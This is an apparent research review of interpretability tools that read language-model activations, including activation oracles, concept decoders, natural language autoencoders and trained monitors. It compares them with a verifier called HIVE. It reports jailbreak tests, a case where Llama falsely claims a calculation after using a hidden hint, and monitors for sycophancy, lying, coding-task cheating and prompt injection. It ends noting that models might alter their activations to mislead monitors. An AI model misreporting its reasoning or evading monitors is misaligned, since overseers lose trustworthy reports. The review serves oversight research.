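An oracle answers whether or not it has found the relevant information. It names the right word in 21% of Taboo cases and a wrong one in the rest, and Karvonen and colleagues note that they didn't train it to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes vague answers, confidently invented answers, and apparent successes that come from text inversion.

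Small changes in a question's wording can matter as much as changes in the evidence. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an oracle had to predict a model's answer before the model had finished reasoning. Given the same 16 sets of activations, it succeeded twice when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", seven times when asked what the model was recommending, and 11 times when asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive". Naming the options may have brought the question closer to the oracle's training data, but it also made guessing easier. Random guessing between the two options would get at least 11 out of 16 right about one time in ten.

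A failed answer doesn't show that the activations lack the information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. If an oracle answered that Dream had never considered "Helen", the user would have to check that the same question wording works in cases where the answer is known before trusting the answer.

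For yes-or-no questions, the oracle's logits are more useful than the word it writes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) tested whether an oracle could detect sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer towards the user's opinion. The written answers were right only half the time, because the oracle usually wrote "No". But the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. HIVE's continuous score has a similar advantage over its hard decision.

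Repeated sampling can provide a measure of confidence for free-form answers, which have no such pair of logits. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word in Taboo, where its single answers were right 46.6% of the time. They sampled ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed. This kept 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of the accepted answers were correct. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number works much less well. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* found that such numbers barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

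### What better data and more evidence contribute

Bauer and colleagues also changed the training recipe. They measured the effects on AObench, their collection of 11 tests for oracles, with scores adjusted so that 0 is chance level. They trained each oracle on 50 million tokens from or about Qwen3-8B, and used three training runs per recipe for the main comparisons.

| Change to the original recipe | Effect on the AObench score |
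|---|---|
| New conversational questions | 0.244 → 0.310 |
| The target model's own outputs instead of web text | 0.244 → 0.274 |
| Layer 22 instead of layer 18 | +0.025 |
| Five neighbouring layers, 21 to 25 | About +0.05 |
| Stronger injection | Small gain |
| All changes together | 0.244 → 0.435 |

Replacing Pan and colleagues' questions produced the largest gain of any single change. Bauer and colleagues suspected that the answers to many of those questions were hard to find in the activations, so training on them rewarded guessing. To write the new questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two and asks about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but may be answerable from that part's activations. For example, if the target model were working out who Hermione's mother was, the split could come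 just before it gave a name, and the question could ask which name it would give.

Using the target model's own outputs for context prediction follows a similar idea. The model's activations help determine the next sentence when the model writes it, but may contain little about the next sentence of a web page written by a person. The measured gain was only 0.03. HIVE already has this advantage because it records Dream's activations while Dream writes the answer.

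Stronger injection means multiplying the added vector by a constant, which is two in the final recipe. This had a small effect overall but raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%. Bauer and colleagues suggest that language models are adapted to tokens that each contribute only a little, so a vector that contains most of the evidence needs extra weight. They tried a range of multipliers. Replacing the input embedding instead of adding to it gave no similar benefit and performed worse in their informal trials.

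The full recipe raised the hallucination score from 68.8% to 84.6%, where a higher score means fewer hallucinations. The specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, but many answers were still vague. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and consider the oracle's greater ease of use more important. They also warn that the language models grading open answers are unreliable.

Better data helped, and so did giving the oracle activations from more token positions, which reduced hallucinations roughly in proportion to the number of positions. In one test, the original oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It needed about 20 activations to match Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text.

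Fifty of these activations contain 204,800 numbers, 100 times as many as HIVE's 16 evidence units. This result is a reason to test larger budgets and uncompressed vectors. It doesn't show that HIVE's budget is too small, because explaining a change of mind may draw on many positions, while judging a short answer may not. Bauer and colleagues' layer comparison more directly supports giving the reader several layers at once, as HIVE does.

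Their oracle also has no selector. It trains on random subsets of the available positions, so no particular combination is out of distribution for it, whereas random evidence may be for HIVE's verifier. Training HIVE on random units would show whether its verifier could learn to find the useful ones without a selector.

Oracles are more flexible than linear probes, but when Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, each with a single fixed question, the oracles consistently matched the probes and never clearly beat them. An oracle that reads only activations would therefore probably do no better than a good probe at flagging "Leda" as wrong.

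### Predictive concept decoders: a short list of concepts

An oracle's answer doesn't show which features of the activations led to it. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an encoder chooses a short list of concepts and a decoder answers questions from that list alone, which makes the evidence behind an answer easier to inspect.

The encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each of which is a direction in the target model's activation space. For the activation a at each token, it computes

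a′ = W₂ × TopK(W₁a + b).

The matrix W₁ and the constants b produce a score for each concept. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero, and W₂ turns the result back into a vector of the original length. If there were only four concepts, with scores of 0.2, 3.1, 1.4 and −0.5, and TopK kept the two highest, the result would be 0, 3.1, 1.4 and 0.

The concept encoder compresses each activation by a factor of about 145. It takes about 196 bits to specify which 16 concepts are active and another 256 to give their strengths at 16 bits each, while the original activation of 4,096 numbers takes 65,536 bits at the same precision. One of HIVE's evidence units takes 2,048 bits, but HIVE passes on only 16 units for a whole answer, while the concept encoder passes on 16 concepts for every token it reads.

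The decoder is a copy of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with LoRA additions. It never receives the original activations, and the encoder never receives the question. The encoder therefore has to select concepts that are useful for many possible questions.

Huang and colleagues first train both parts on web text, which they cut into passages of 48 tokens. The target model reads the first 32 tokens, and the encoder compresses its activations at the last 16 of these. The decoder then has to predict the remaining 16 tokens, s₁ to s₁₆, one at a time:

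loss = −Σ log P(sₜ | concepts, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁).

The decoder doesn't see the first 32 tokens, so it can get information about them only through the concepts. Like HIVE's selector, the encoder makes a discrete choice, and concepts that it never chooses can drop out of training. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the dictionary became inactive. Adding a loss term that moves unused concepts closer to the current activations kept more than 90% of the dictionary active.

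Huang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user. In one example, the system message identifies the user as a woman, and the user asks about difficulty concentrating. The encoder reads activations only from the user's message, but the active concepts include one for words such as "she" and "girl". On held-out questions about gender and age, the decoder was about as accurate as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations, when the encoder had trained on at least 36 million tokens.

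### Jailbreaks, hints and hidden concepts

Huang and colleagues tested the decoder on three kinds of behaviour it hadn't trained on. The first was jailbreaking, in which a disguised request gets a model to give dangerous instructions. They applied three disguises to 50 harmful requests and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the request was presented as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action in 50% of cases. A LatentQA decoder and Llama, when asked directly, both stayed below 30%.

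With a more complicated disguise, the short list discarded too much information. Removing the bottleneck at test time more than tripled the recognition rate, even though the decoder had never trained on such inputs. Results also depended on how the question was worded, so Huang and colleagues tried three wordings and counted only the best one for each method and disguise.

In the test with hints, Llama had to give prime numbers that it couldn't recall, such as the 9,950th, and the prompt included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards how it had found the answer, Llama usually claimed to have used a clever calculation. Decoders that read its activations revealed the hint much more often. The version without the bottleneck did best, followed closely by LatentQA. The version with 16 concepts had some success only after the longest training tested, on 72 million tokens.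 But the activations came from the message that contained the hint, so a decoder could succeed by recovering that text.

The hidden concepts are a cleaner test because they never appear in the text. Huang and colleagues added a vector for one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to Llama's activations while it processed the word "Hi." They then asked what the assistant was thinking about. The user's message was always the same, so the correct answer had to come from the added vector. The concept decoder named something directly relevant much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself.

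The list of concepts also lets users check the decoder's claims. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability in about half of the cases. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support because a separate procedure wrote the description. But the support is weak because the same description lists full stops first, and these occur in almost any text. Comparing how often the concept is active for refused and harmless requests would show whether it is related to refusals.

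This design also reduces HIVE's risk that the choice of evidence reveals the verdict. The concept encoder trains without access to the questions that will follow, so it can't learn a code for one particular verdict. But the encoder and decoder train together, so they could still develop a code that helps predict text without matching the concepts' written descriptions.

### Natural language autoencoders: text as the bottleneck

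*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with ordinary text. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description of a single activation, and another, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, so this stage needs no questions or labels. Reconstructions are scored by the fraction of the activations' variance they explain, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. The system scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on text summaries, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Descriptions can contain false statements even when the reconstruction is good. For a text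 about Korean historical records, the verbaliser got the general subject right but named a specific source that the text never mentioned. The descriptions do capture some information that affects the target model's behaviour. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits in one description, then shifted the model's activation accordingly, the model changed its planned rhyme about half the time. The verbaliser can't be given questions, so a user interested in "Helen" would have to look for the name in the description.

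### Should the reader also see the text?

All these readers except HIVE work without the target model's text. This makes it easier to attribute an answer to the activations, but the readers lack evidence that a practical monitor would normally have. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares several approaches to detecting behaviour such as sycophancy, lying and cheating on coding tasks, all in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B.

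| Method | Evidence | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model itself | Its own conversation | 0.776 |
| Activation oracle | Activations | 0.796 |
| External monitor | Text | 0.828 |
| Trained observer | Text and its own activations | 0.907 |

The observer is the target model itself, with LoRA adapters and a separate role in the conversation. It trains on questions about the assistant's behaviour, with answers taken from what the assistant did. It needs no injected vectors because it can attend to the activations the same network computed for the conversation.

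The observer's lead over the external monitor fits HIVE's finding that text and activations work better together, but the observer also had training that the monitor lacked. Two larger models trained on the same data without access to Qwen's activations scored only 0.684 and 0.647, worse than the untrained external monitor, so they are a poor measure of how well a text-only system could do. Some tests are also small, and the one for cheating on coding tasks has only 40 cases.

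None of these results shows what an activation oracle would gain from also reading the text. HIVE's matched comparison is more informative here, but only for a single question. The final table compares HIVE's design with the others.

| System | Compression | Where evidence enters | Training signal | Output | Reader sees the target's text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE | 64 numbers per projected activation, 16 units per answer | Input embeddings before the prompt | A judge's labels | Score and verdict in a fixed format | Yes |
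| LatentQA | None | Layer 0, replacing the decoder's activations | Answers about known instructions | Answer to any question | No |
| Activation oracle | None | After the second layer, added at placeholders | Nearby text, class labels and known instructions | Answer to any question | No |
| Predictive concept decoder | 16 of 32,768 concepts per token | Layer 0, as artificial tokens | Upcoming text, then questions about the user | Answer to any question | No |
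| Natural language autoencoder | A written description | Input embedding of one special token | Text summaries, then reconstruction of the activation | Description, without a question | No |

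## Does the verifier read internal state, or infer the answer from text?

Suppose HIVE's verifier rejects "Leda" and adds that the target model hesitated between two names. The rejection may depend on the prefix, the prefix may contain information that the question and answer lack, and the remark about hesitation may be true. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
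|---|---|
| The verifier's output depends on the prefix | Changing only the prefix changes the output |
| The prefix contains information absent from the text | The verifier beats a strong reader of the text, or tells apart cases with identical text |
| The verifier's explanation is true | The explanation matches a fact about the target model that researchers can check separately |

### Changing the prefix and keeping the text

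Zhao and colleagues tested whether the output depends on the prefix, using Dream on TriviaQA.

| Version | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Intact prefix | 92.36 | 95.37 |
| Prefixes shuffled between answers | 88.57 | 90.75 |
| Prefix removed at test time | 86.64 | 90.03 |
| Verifier retrained without a prefix | 88.54 | 91.75 |

Removing the prefix at test time lowers AUROC by 5.72 points. For LLaDA on HotpotQA, AUROC fell from 90.94 to 85.71. The trained verifier clearly relies on its prefix, but these drops overstate how much the prefix contributes. The verifier always had 16 vectors in front of its prompt during training, so removing them is disruptive in itself. The text-only verifier for LLaDA reaches 89.21, so the prefix improves AUROC by only 1.73 points, about a third of the 5.23 points lost when it is removed. The test that replaces the chosen units with random ones has a similar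 weakness.

Retraining the verifier without a prefix avoids the disruption and measures how well it performs from the text alone. But HIVE's lead over the retrained verifier could come from something other than the content of the vectors, such as the encoder's extra weights, the 16 extra positions or the more detailed training target.

Shuffling is the most informative of these tests because it changes the least. If the answer "Leda" is paired with the vectors from an answer about a football club, the verifier still gets 16 vectors of the kind it usually gets, but they no longer match the answer. Removing this match eliminates HIVE's lead in AUROC.

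Zhao and colleagues don't state whether they retrained the verifier on shuffled prefixes, but its score in the table matches the text-only verifier's, which suggests that they did. A verifier that relies on its prefix should do worse than a text-only verifier when given another answer's vectors. As a rough estimate, suppose that the verifier adds up independent evidence from the text and the prefix, with normally distributed scores. To raise AUROC from 88.54% to 92.36%, the prefix evidence alone would need an AUROC of about 78%. Shuffling the prefixes would then add noise and lower the combined AUROC to about 83%. A verifier retrained on shuffled prefixes would instead learn to ignore them and match the text-only verifier.

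The result supports HIVE whether Zhao and colleagues kept the trained verifier unchanged or retrained it with HIVE's usual output format. In the first case, the verifier depends on vectors from the answer under review. In the second, the extra weights, positions and training target don't help by themselves, so HIVE's lead over the text-only verifier must come from vectors that match the answer.

Shuffling can't separate the content of the vectors from the selector's choice, because the prefix also encodes each unit's step, layer and weight. Nor does it show how the verifier uses the prefix. Swapping prefixes only between answers that are both wrong or both correct could show this. If AUROC stayed near 92, the verifier would be using the prefix as a general signal of error, much like a probe's score. If AUROC fell, the verifier would be relating the vectors to the particular answer.

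### Whose knowledge does a reader report?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from prompting the model. They tested two methods that put activations into words, the LatentQA decoder and Patchscopes, on the kinds of fact that Pan and colleagues used, such as a country's currency. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original phrase and the question as text, without activations.

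| Method | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

The decoder's success on these facts therefore doesn't show that it reads anything beyond the input text. Li and colleagues also showed how it could succeed by text inversion. They trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer 15 activations. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text, again with an average accuracy of 64%.

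Text inversion in this simple form can't explain HIVE's gain, because the verifier already has the question and answer, and recovering the word "Leda" from a vector would add no information. The verifier would learn something new if it recovered "Helen" from a position that Dream had not yet filled, since the text doesn't contain that name.

Li and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama on invented people with invented attributes, so the target model had learned facts that the reader had not. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes, including country and favourite food. In an easier version, each person's attributes fitted the apparent origin of their name, and the LatentQA decoder named the right country in 72% of cases. Accuracy fell to 3% when Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people, because the decoder had mostly been inferring the country from the names.

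Another test reversed the mismatch, using a decoder that had learned about the invented people and a target model that had not. The decoder still gave the attributes from its own training in 27% of cases on average. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but the decoder could not have read any of them from the target model's activations, because the target model had never learned the attributes.

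A reader with broader training can do better. Activation oracles reached about 14% on PersonaQA, a similar test, so at least some of the information in their answers comes from the target model. Reading across model families is harder, and a LatentQA decoder built on Ministral and trained on Llama's activations averaged only 8% on the original facts. HIVE's verifier also reads another model's activations, and its gains show that training can overcome this difficulty for a single, fixed question.

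### Is the signal specific to the target model?

Activations may help predict a model's errors mainly because they reflect how difficult a question is, and another model's activations could reflect that too. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Some used the model's own activations, and others used those of a different language model or of an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for uses such as search. On factual questions, probes on the model's own activations had only a small advantage over probes on the embedding model, and for two of the three models they did about as well as probes on another language model. On mathematics questions, probes on the model's own activations had no advantage over probes on the other language model or the embedding model.

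These averages include many questions that the models all get right or all get wrong. Discussing the same work in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) note that a difference can emerge on questions where the models disagree.

Zhao and colleagues did not run a control of this kind. They could judge Dream's answers with LLaDA's evidence for the same questions, after retraining the selector and verifier. If most of the gain survived, the prefix would mainly convey how difficult the question is. A fine-tuned text-only verifier already learns something about difficulty from the wording, so HIVE's gain over it probably reflects more than difficulty, but nobody has measured how much more.

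### Does the original run matter?

Oldfield and colleagues asked whether a monitor that can run the target model also needs the activations from the original run. In their main task, a model reads an anecdote from an online forum and judges whether its author was in the wrong. The user adds a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong". The model answers with a single letter and no written reasoning.

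Oldfield and colleagues kept only the cases in which the answer agreed with the hint. The monitor then had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The correct label comes from running the model without the hint. The task is a good test of privileged information because the same transcript can come from a model that followed the hint or from one that would have given the same answer anyway.

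The monitor is the target model itself, with small LoRA additions that become active only after the answer. It can attend to the stored keys and values from the conversation but cannot change them. Oldfield and colleagues tested whether such a monitor can read internal state by adding a random vector, with a positive or negative sign, to Qwen3-14B's activations. The monitor learned to report the sign, even though the text gave no clue to it.

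They then compared monitors that read the original activations with monitors that read activations from three kinds of altered replay:

- In the paraphrased replay, a language model has reworded the anecdote while preserving its meaning.
- In the single-message replay, the text is unchanged, but the whole conversation appears inside one user message, with tags to show who wrote what.
- In the replay with a system prompt, the text and format are unchanged, but an opening message announces that this is a replay of an earlier run.

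In each replay, the target model processes the conversation again in a different context, so its activations differ from those that produced the answer. Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested a separate monitor on each kind of activations, always with the labels from the original run. They repeated every experiment on five random splits of the data.

| Source of evidence | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
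|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased replay | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Single-message replay | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Replay with a system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Difference between the two answers' log-probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Replays with the exact text recover nearly all of the AUROC. The original activations add 0.004 to 0.014 AUROC over the strongest control for each model, and the 95% confidence interval for this gain excludes zero for every model except Gemma-4-12B. In a second task, a coding agent reviews a proposed software change, and the data it retrieves contains an injected instruction to accept the change. The gain there was about 0.01 for both models tested.

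These gains look small partly because the controls leave little room for improvement. For Qwen3-32B, the gain of 0.014 means the monitor puts roughly 30% fewer pairs of examples in the wrong order. The original run therefore contains something useful that a replay lacks, although most of the evidence is also present in the replay.

The paraphrased replay loses more, between 0.07 and 0.10. Rewording an anecdote can change the model's behaviour as well as its activations. For Qwen3-14B, the answer without the hint changed in about one in six examples. Oldfield and colleagues analysed these examples separately, using the original wording and labels. All methods did worse on them, but the monitor with the original activations had the highest average AUROC for all four models, often by a wider margin than on the other examples. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there are only about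 130 to 170 such test examples per model.

The measure in the last row of the table needs no trained monitor. It captures how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer to the alternative, since a model with only a weak preference would probably have answered differently without the hint. This measure does almost as well as the monitors overall, but its AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower on the examples where rewording changed the behaviour than on the rest. The monitors must therefore be using more than the model's confidence in its answer. HIVE may also do so, but its experiments don't compare the prefix with a verifier that receives Dream's token probabilities.

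The original activations also helped in a version of the task where the monitor read a run without the hint and predicted whether adding it would change the model's answer. The monitor's advantage therefore doesn't depend on access to the model's response to the hint.

### Why HIVE gains more over text alone

HIVE improves AUROC by an average of 3.15 points, more than twice the largest gain in Oldfield and colleagues' experiments (1.4 points). The two results don't conflict, because the gains are measured against different baselines.

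Oldfield and colleagues' controls remove only the target model's original run. The monitor still runs that model on the conversation, so it can use the model's knowledge and its response to the text. HIVE's text-only verifier is a different model, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5, and never runs Dream or LLaDA. HIVE's gain over this verifier therefore includes any benefit from information that could be obtained by running Dream again on its finished answer. If Dream had high uncertainty about "Leda" while generating it, much of that uncertainty might reappear in the second run.

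The matching control would feed the question and finished answer back through Dream, record the activations from that pass, and retrain the selector and verifier on them. If most of the 3.15-point gain remained, HIVE would be benefiting from access to Dream rather than from a record of how Dream wrote the answer. HIVE could then check finished answers without recording anything during generation.

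Activations recorded during the original run may matter more for a diffusion model like Dream than for the autoregressive models in Oldfield and colleagues' study. An autoregressive model's activations can be recomputed from its weights and the exact transcript. Oldfield and colleagues rebuilt their "original" activations by replaying the transcript unchanged, and monitors trained on these did almost exactly as well as monitors trained on live ones. Dream's finished answer doesn't show which words it filled in first, and one pass over that answer can't recreate the activations from a half-masked draft. Those activations could contain evidence that a replay would miss.

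The same doubt applies to activation oracles, because they start as copies of the target model. Bauer and colleagues trained a version that received the text leading up to the activations instead of the activations themselves. In principle, such a model can recompute the internal state from the text. It performed about as well as an oracle in one early run, but the researchers are too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. If the result held up, they argue, oracles would be no better than this text-based version for monitoring. Oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains a given piece of information.

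### Text inversion, vagueness and confident errors

HIVE's rationales come from a template, so they can't show whether a verifier explains activations truthfully. Activation oracles do write their own explanations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks the oracles weren't trained on. The oracles' answers were often too vague to prove wrong, and when asked for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up.

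Text inversion was a simpler explanation for many apparent successes. Because most of an oracle's training is context prediction, it can answer a question by paraphrasing the nearby text. It can also answer from its own knowledge. On questions about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mostly from what it had learned in its own pretraining.

Three tasks in the same work offered no useful text to recover, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all of them:

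- Asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written any of it, the oracle gave the same handful of numbers for every problem.
- Given reasoning that justified an answer without mentioning the user, the oracle couldn't reliably tell whether the user's stated preference had changed that answer.
- Given activations from a model working on a logic puzzle with a key fact missing, the oracle couldn't identify what was confusing the model.

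The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to create a different cause, the correct answers mostly restated keywords from the text near the activations. Steering experiments gave clearer evidence that the oracles read internal state. When the researchers steered a model by slightly altering its activations, the oracles detected the change before it became visible in the text, so they couldn't have relied on the text alone.

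Bauer and colleagues dispute the result for user preferences. In their own sycophancy test, the oracle's logits separated the two kinds of case well, even though the oracle usually wrote "No". They concede that hallucinations remain frequent after their improved training, and that in many settings a user could learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

Bauer and colleagues also introduced a test for text inversion. The oracle receives activations from the same words in different contexts, and the test checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only reconstructs those words would give the same answer each time. They report that their new training significantly improved results on this test. This is better evidence than a correct answer to an ordinary question, but it doesn't completely rule out text inversion, because activations also reflect earlier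 text and an oracle could pass by recovering that text.

Better confidence estimates can help a user reject wrong answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compared five ways to estimate confidence, using four oracles that had to recover a secret word from a fine-tuned model. If the user could list the possible words in advance, scoring each candidate directly gave the most accurate answers and the most useful confidence estimates. For free-text answers, agreement among 20 samples was the best calibrated and needed only five labelled words for tuning. However, agreement measures consistency, and an oracle that relies on its own knowledge could give the same wrong answer 20 times.

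### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

A true explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict how the model will behave when conditions change. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this principle to test explanations at scale with an automated pipeline called CHIVE, which is unrelated to HIVE.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the pipeline renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. This supports the explanation that the original names had misled it.

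Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the edit would change a particular behaviour. The edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points in the true cases and by at most 15 in the false ones.

Opus could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The tool was an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into a small number of features with written descriptions. Opus did no better with any of these tools than with the transcript alone, whether the target model was Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini-3.1-Pro didn't change this result, and neither did an overnight search for better prompts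 and settings.

Opus used the tools' output, which sometimes helped, for example by revealing an association that the target model had memorised. But the output misled Opus or omitted the relevant information often enough to cancel the benefit. The descriptions almost always mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected them. Among the cases where the edit mattered, the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated a cause and effect in only 0.6%. Opus had to infer the connection from hints that were often noisy or already in the transcript.

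The activations may still have been informative. Opus had no training in interpreting these tools, whereas HIVE's verifier learns from thousands of labelled answers to extract one signal. Oldfield and colleagues' monitors, which were also trained for their task, did slightly better with activations, even when predicting the effect of a hint in advance. A trained model may therefore find a useful signal in activations that a general description of them leaves out.

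### Blind spots in fine-tuned oracles

An oracle may also fail to report something its evidence clearly contains. In July 2026, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* described a case where training an oracle on the model it was meant to examine made it worse at the task.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B for the Taboo guessing game, each with one secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They then trained oracles on activations from different copies and asked the oracles to name the secret word. The table shows the results for copies that were trained only on the game and would give clues.

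| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, without a secret word | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The blind spot applied mainly to the word the oracle was trained with. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, the oracle trained with "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon". The other oracle did the reverse. All the oracles did worse on copies trained to refuse questions about their secret, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

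The information still reached the oracle. A probe on the oracle's own activations at layer 33 identified the secret word far more often than the 20% expected by chance, even though the oracle often failed to output it. The researchers then switched off the oracle's LoRA additions in one group of layers at a time. Switching them off in layers 18 to 23 restored the most probability to the correct word, so the oracle had apparently learned to represent the word without outputting it.

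The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret word because the word left a trace in all of its training activations but was almost never the answer to a training question, so ignoring it improved performance in training. The experiments cover only one base model and five artificial secrets, so blind spots may be less common elsewhere. The results suggest training an oracle on the original model before using it to examine a fine-tuned version.

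HIVE's verifier could develop a similar blind spot, since it trains only on activations from the model it judges. Something present in all of Dream's answers can't help separate wrong answers from correct ones, so ignoring it wouldn't lower HIVE's scores. The blind spot would matter if someone later adapted the verifier to answer broader questions about Dream. These blind spots arise by accident, but a target model may also be able to alter its activations in ways that mislead models that read them.
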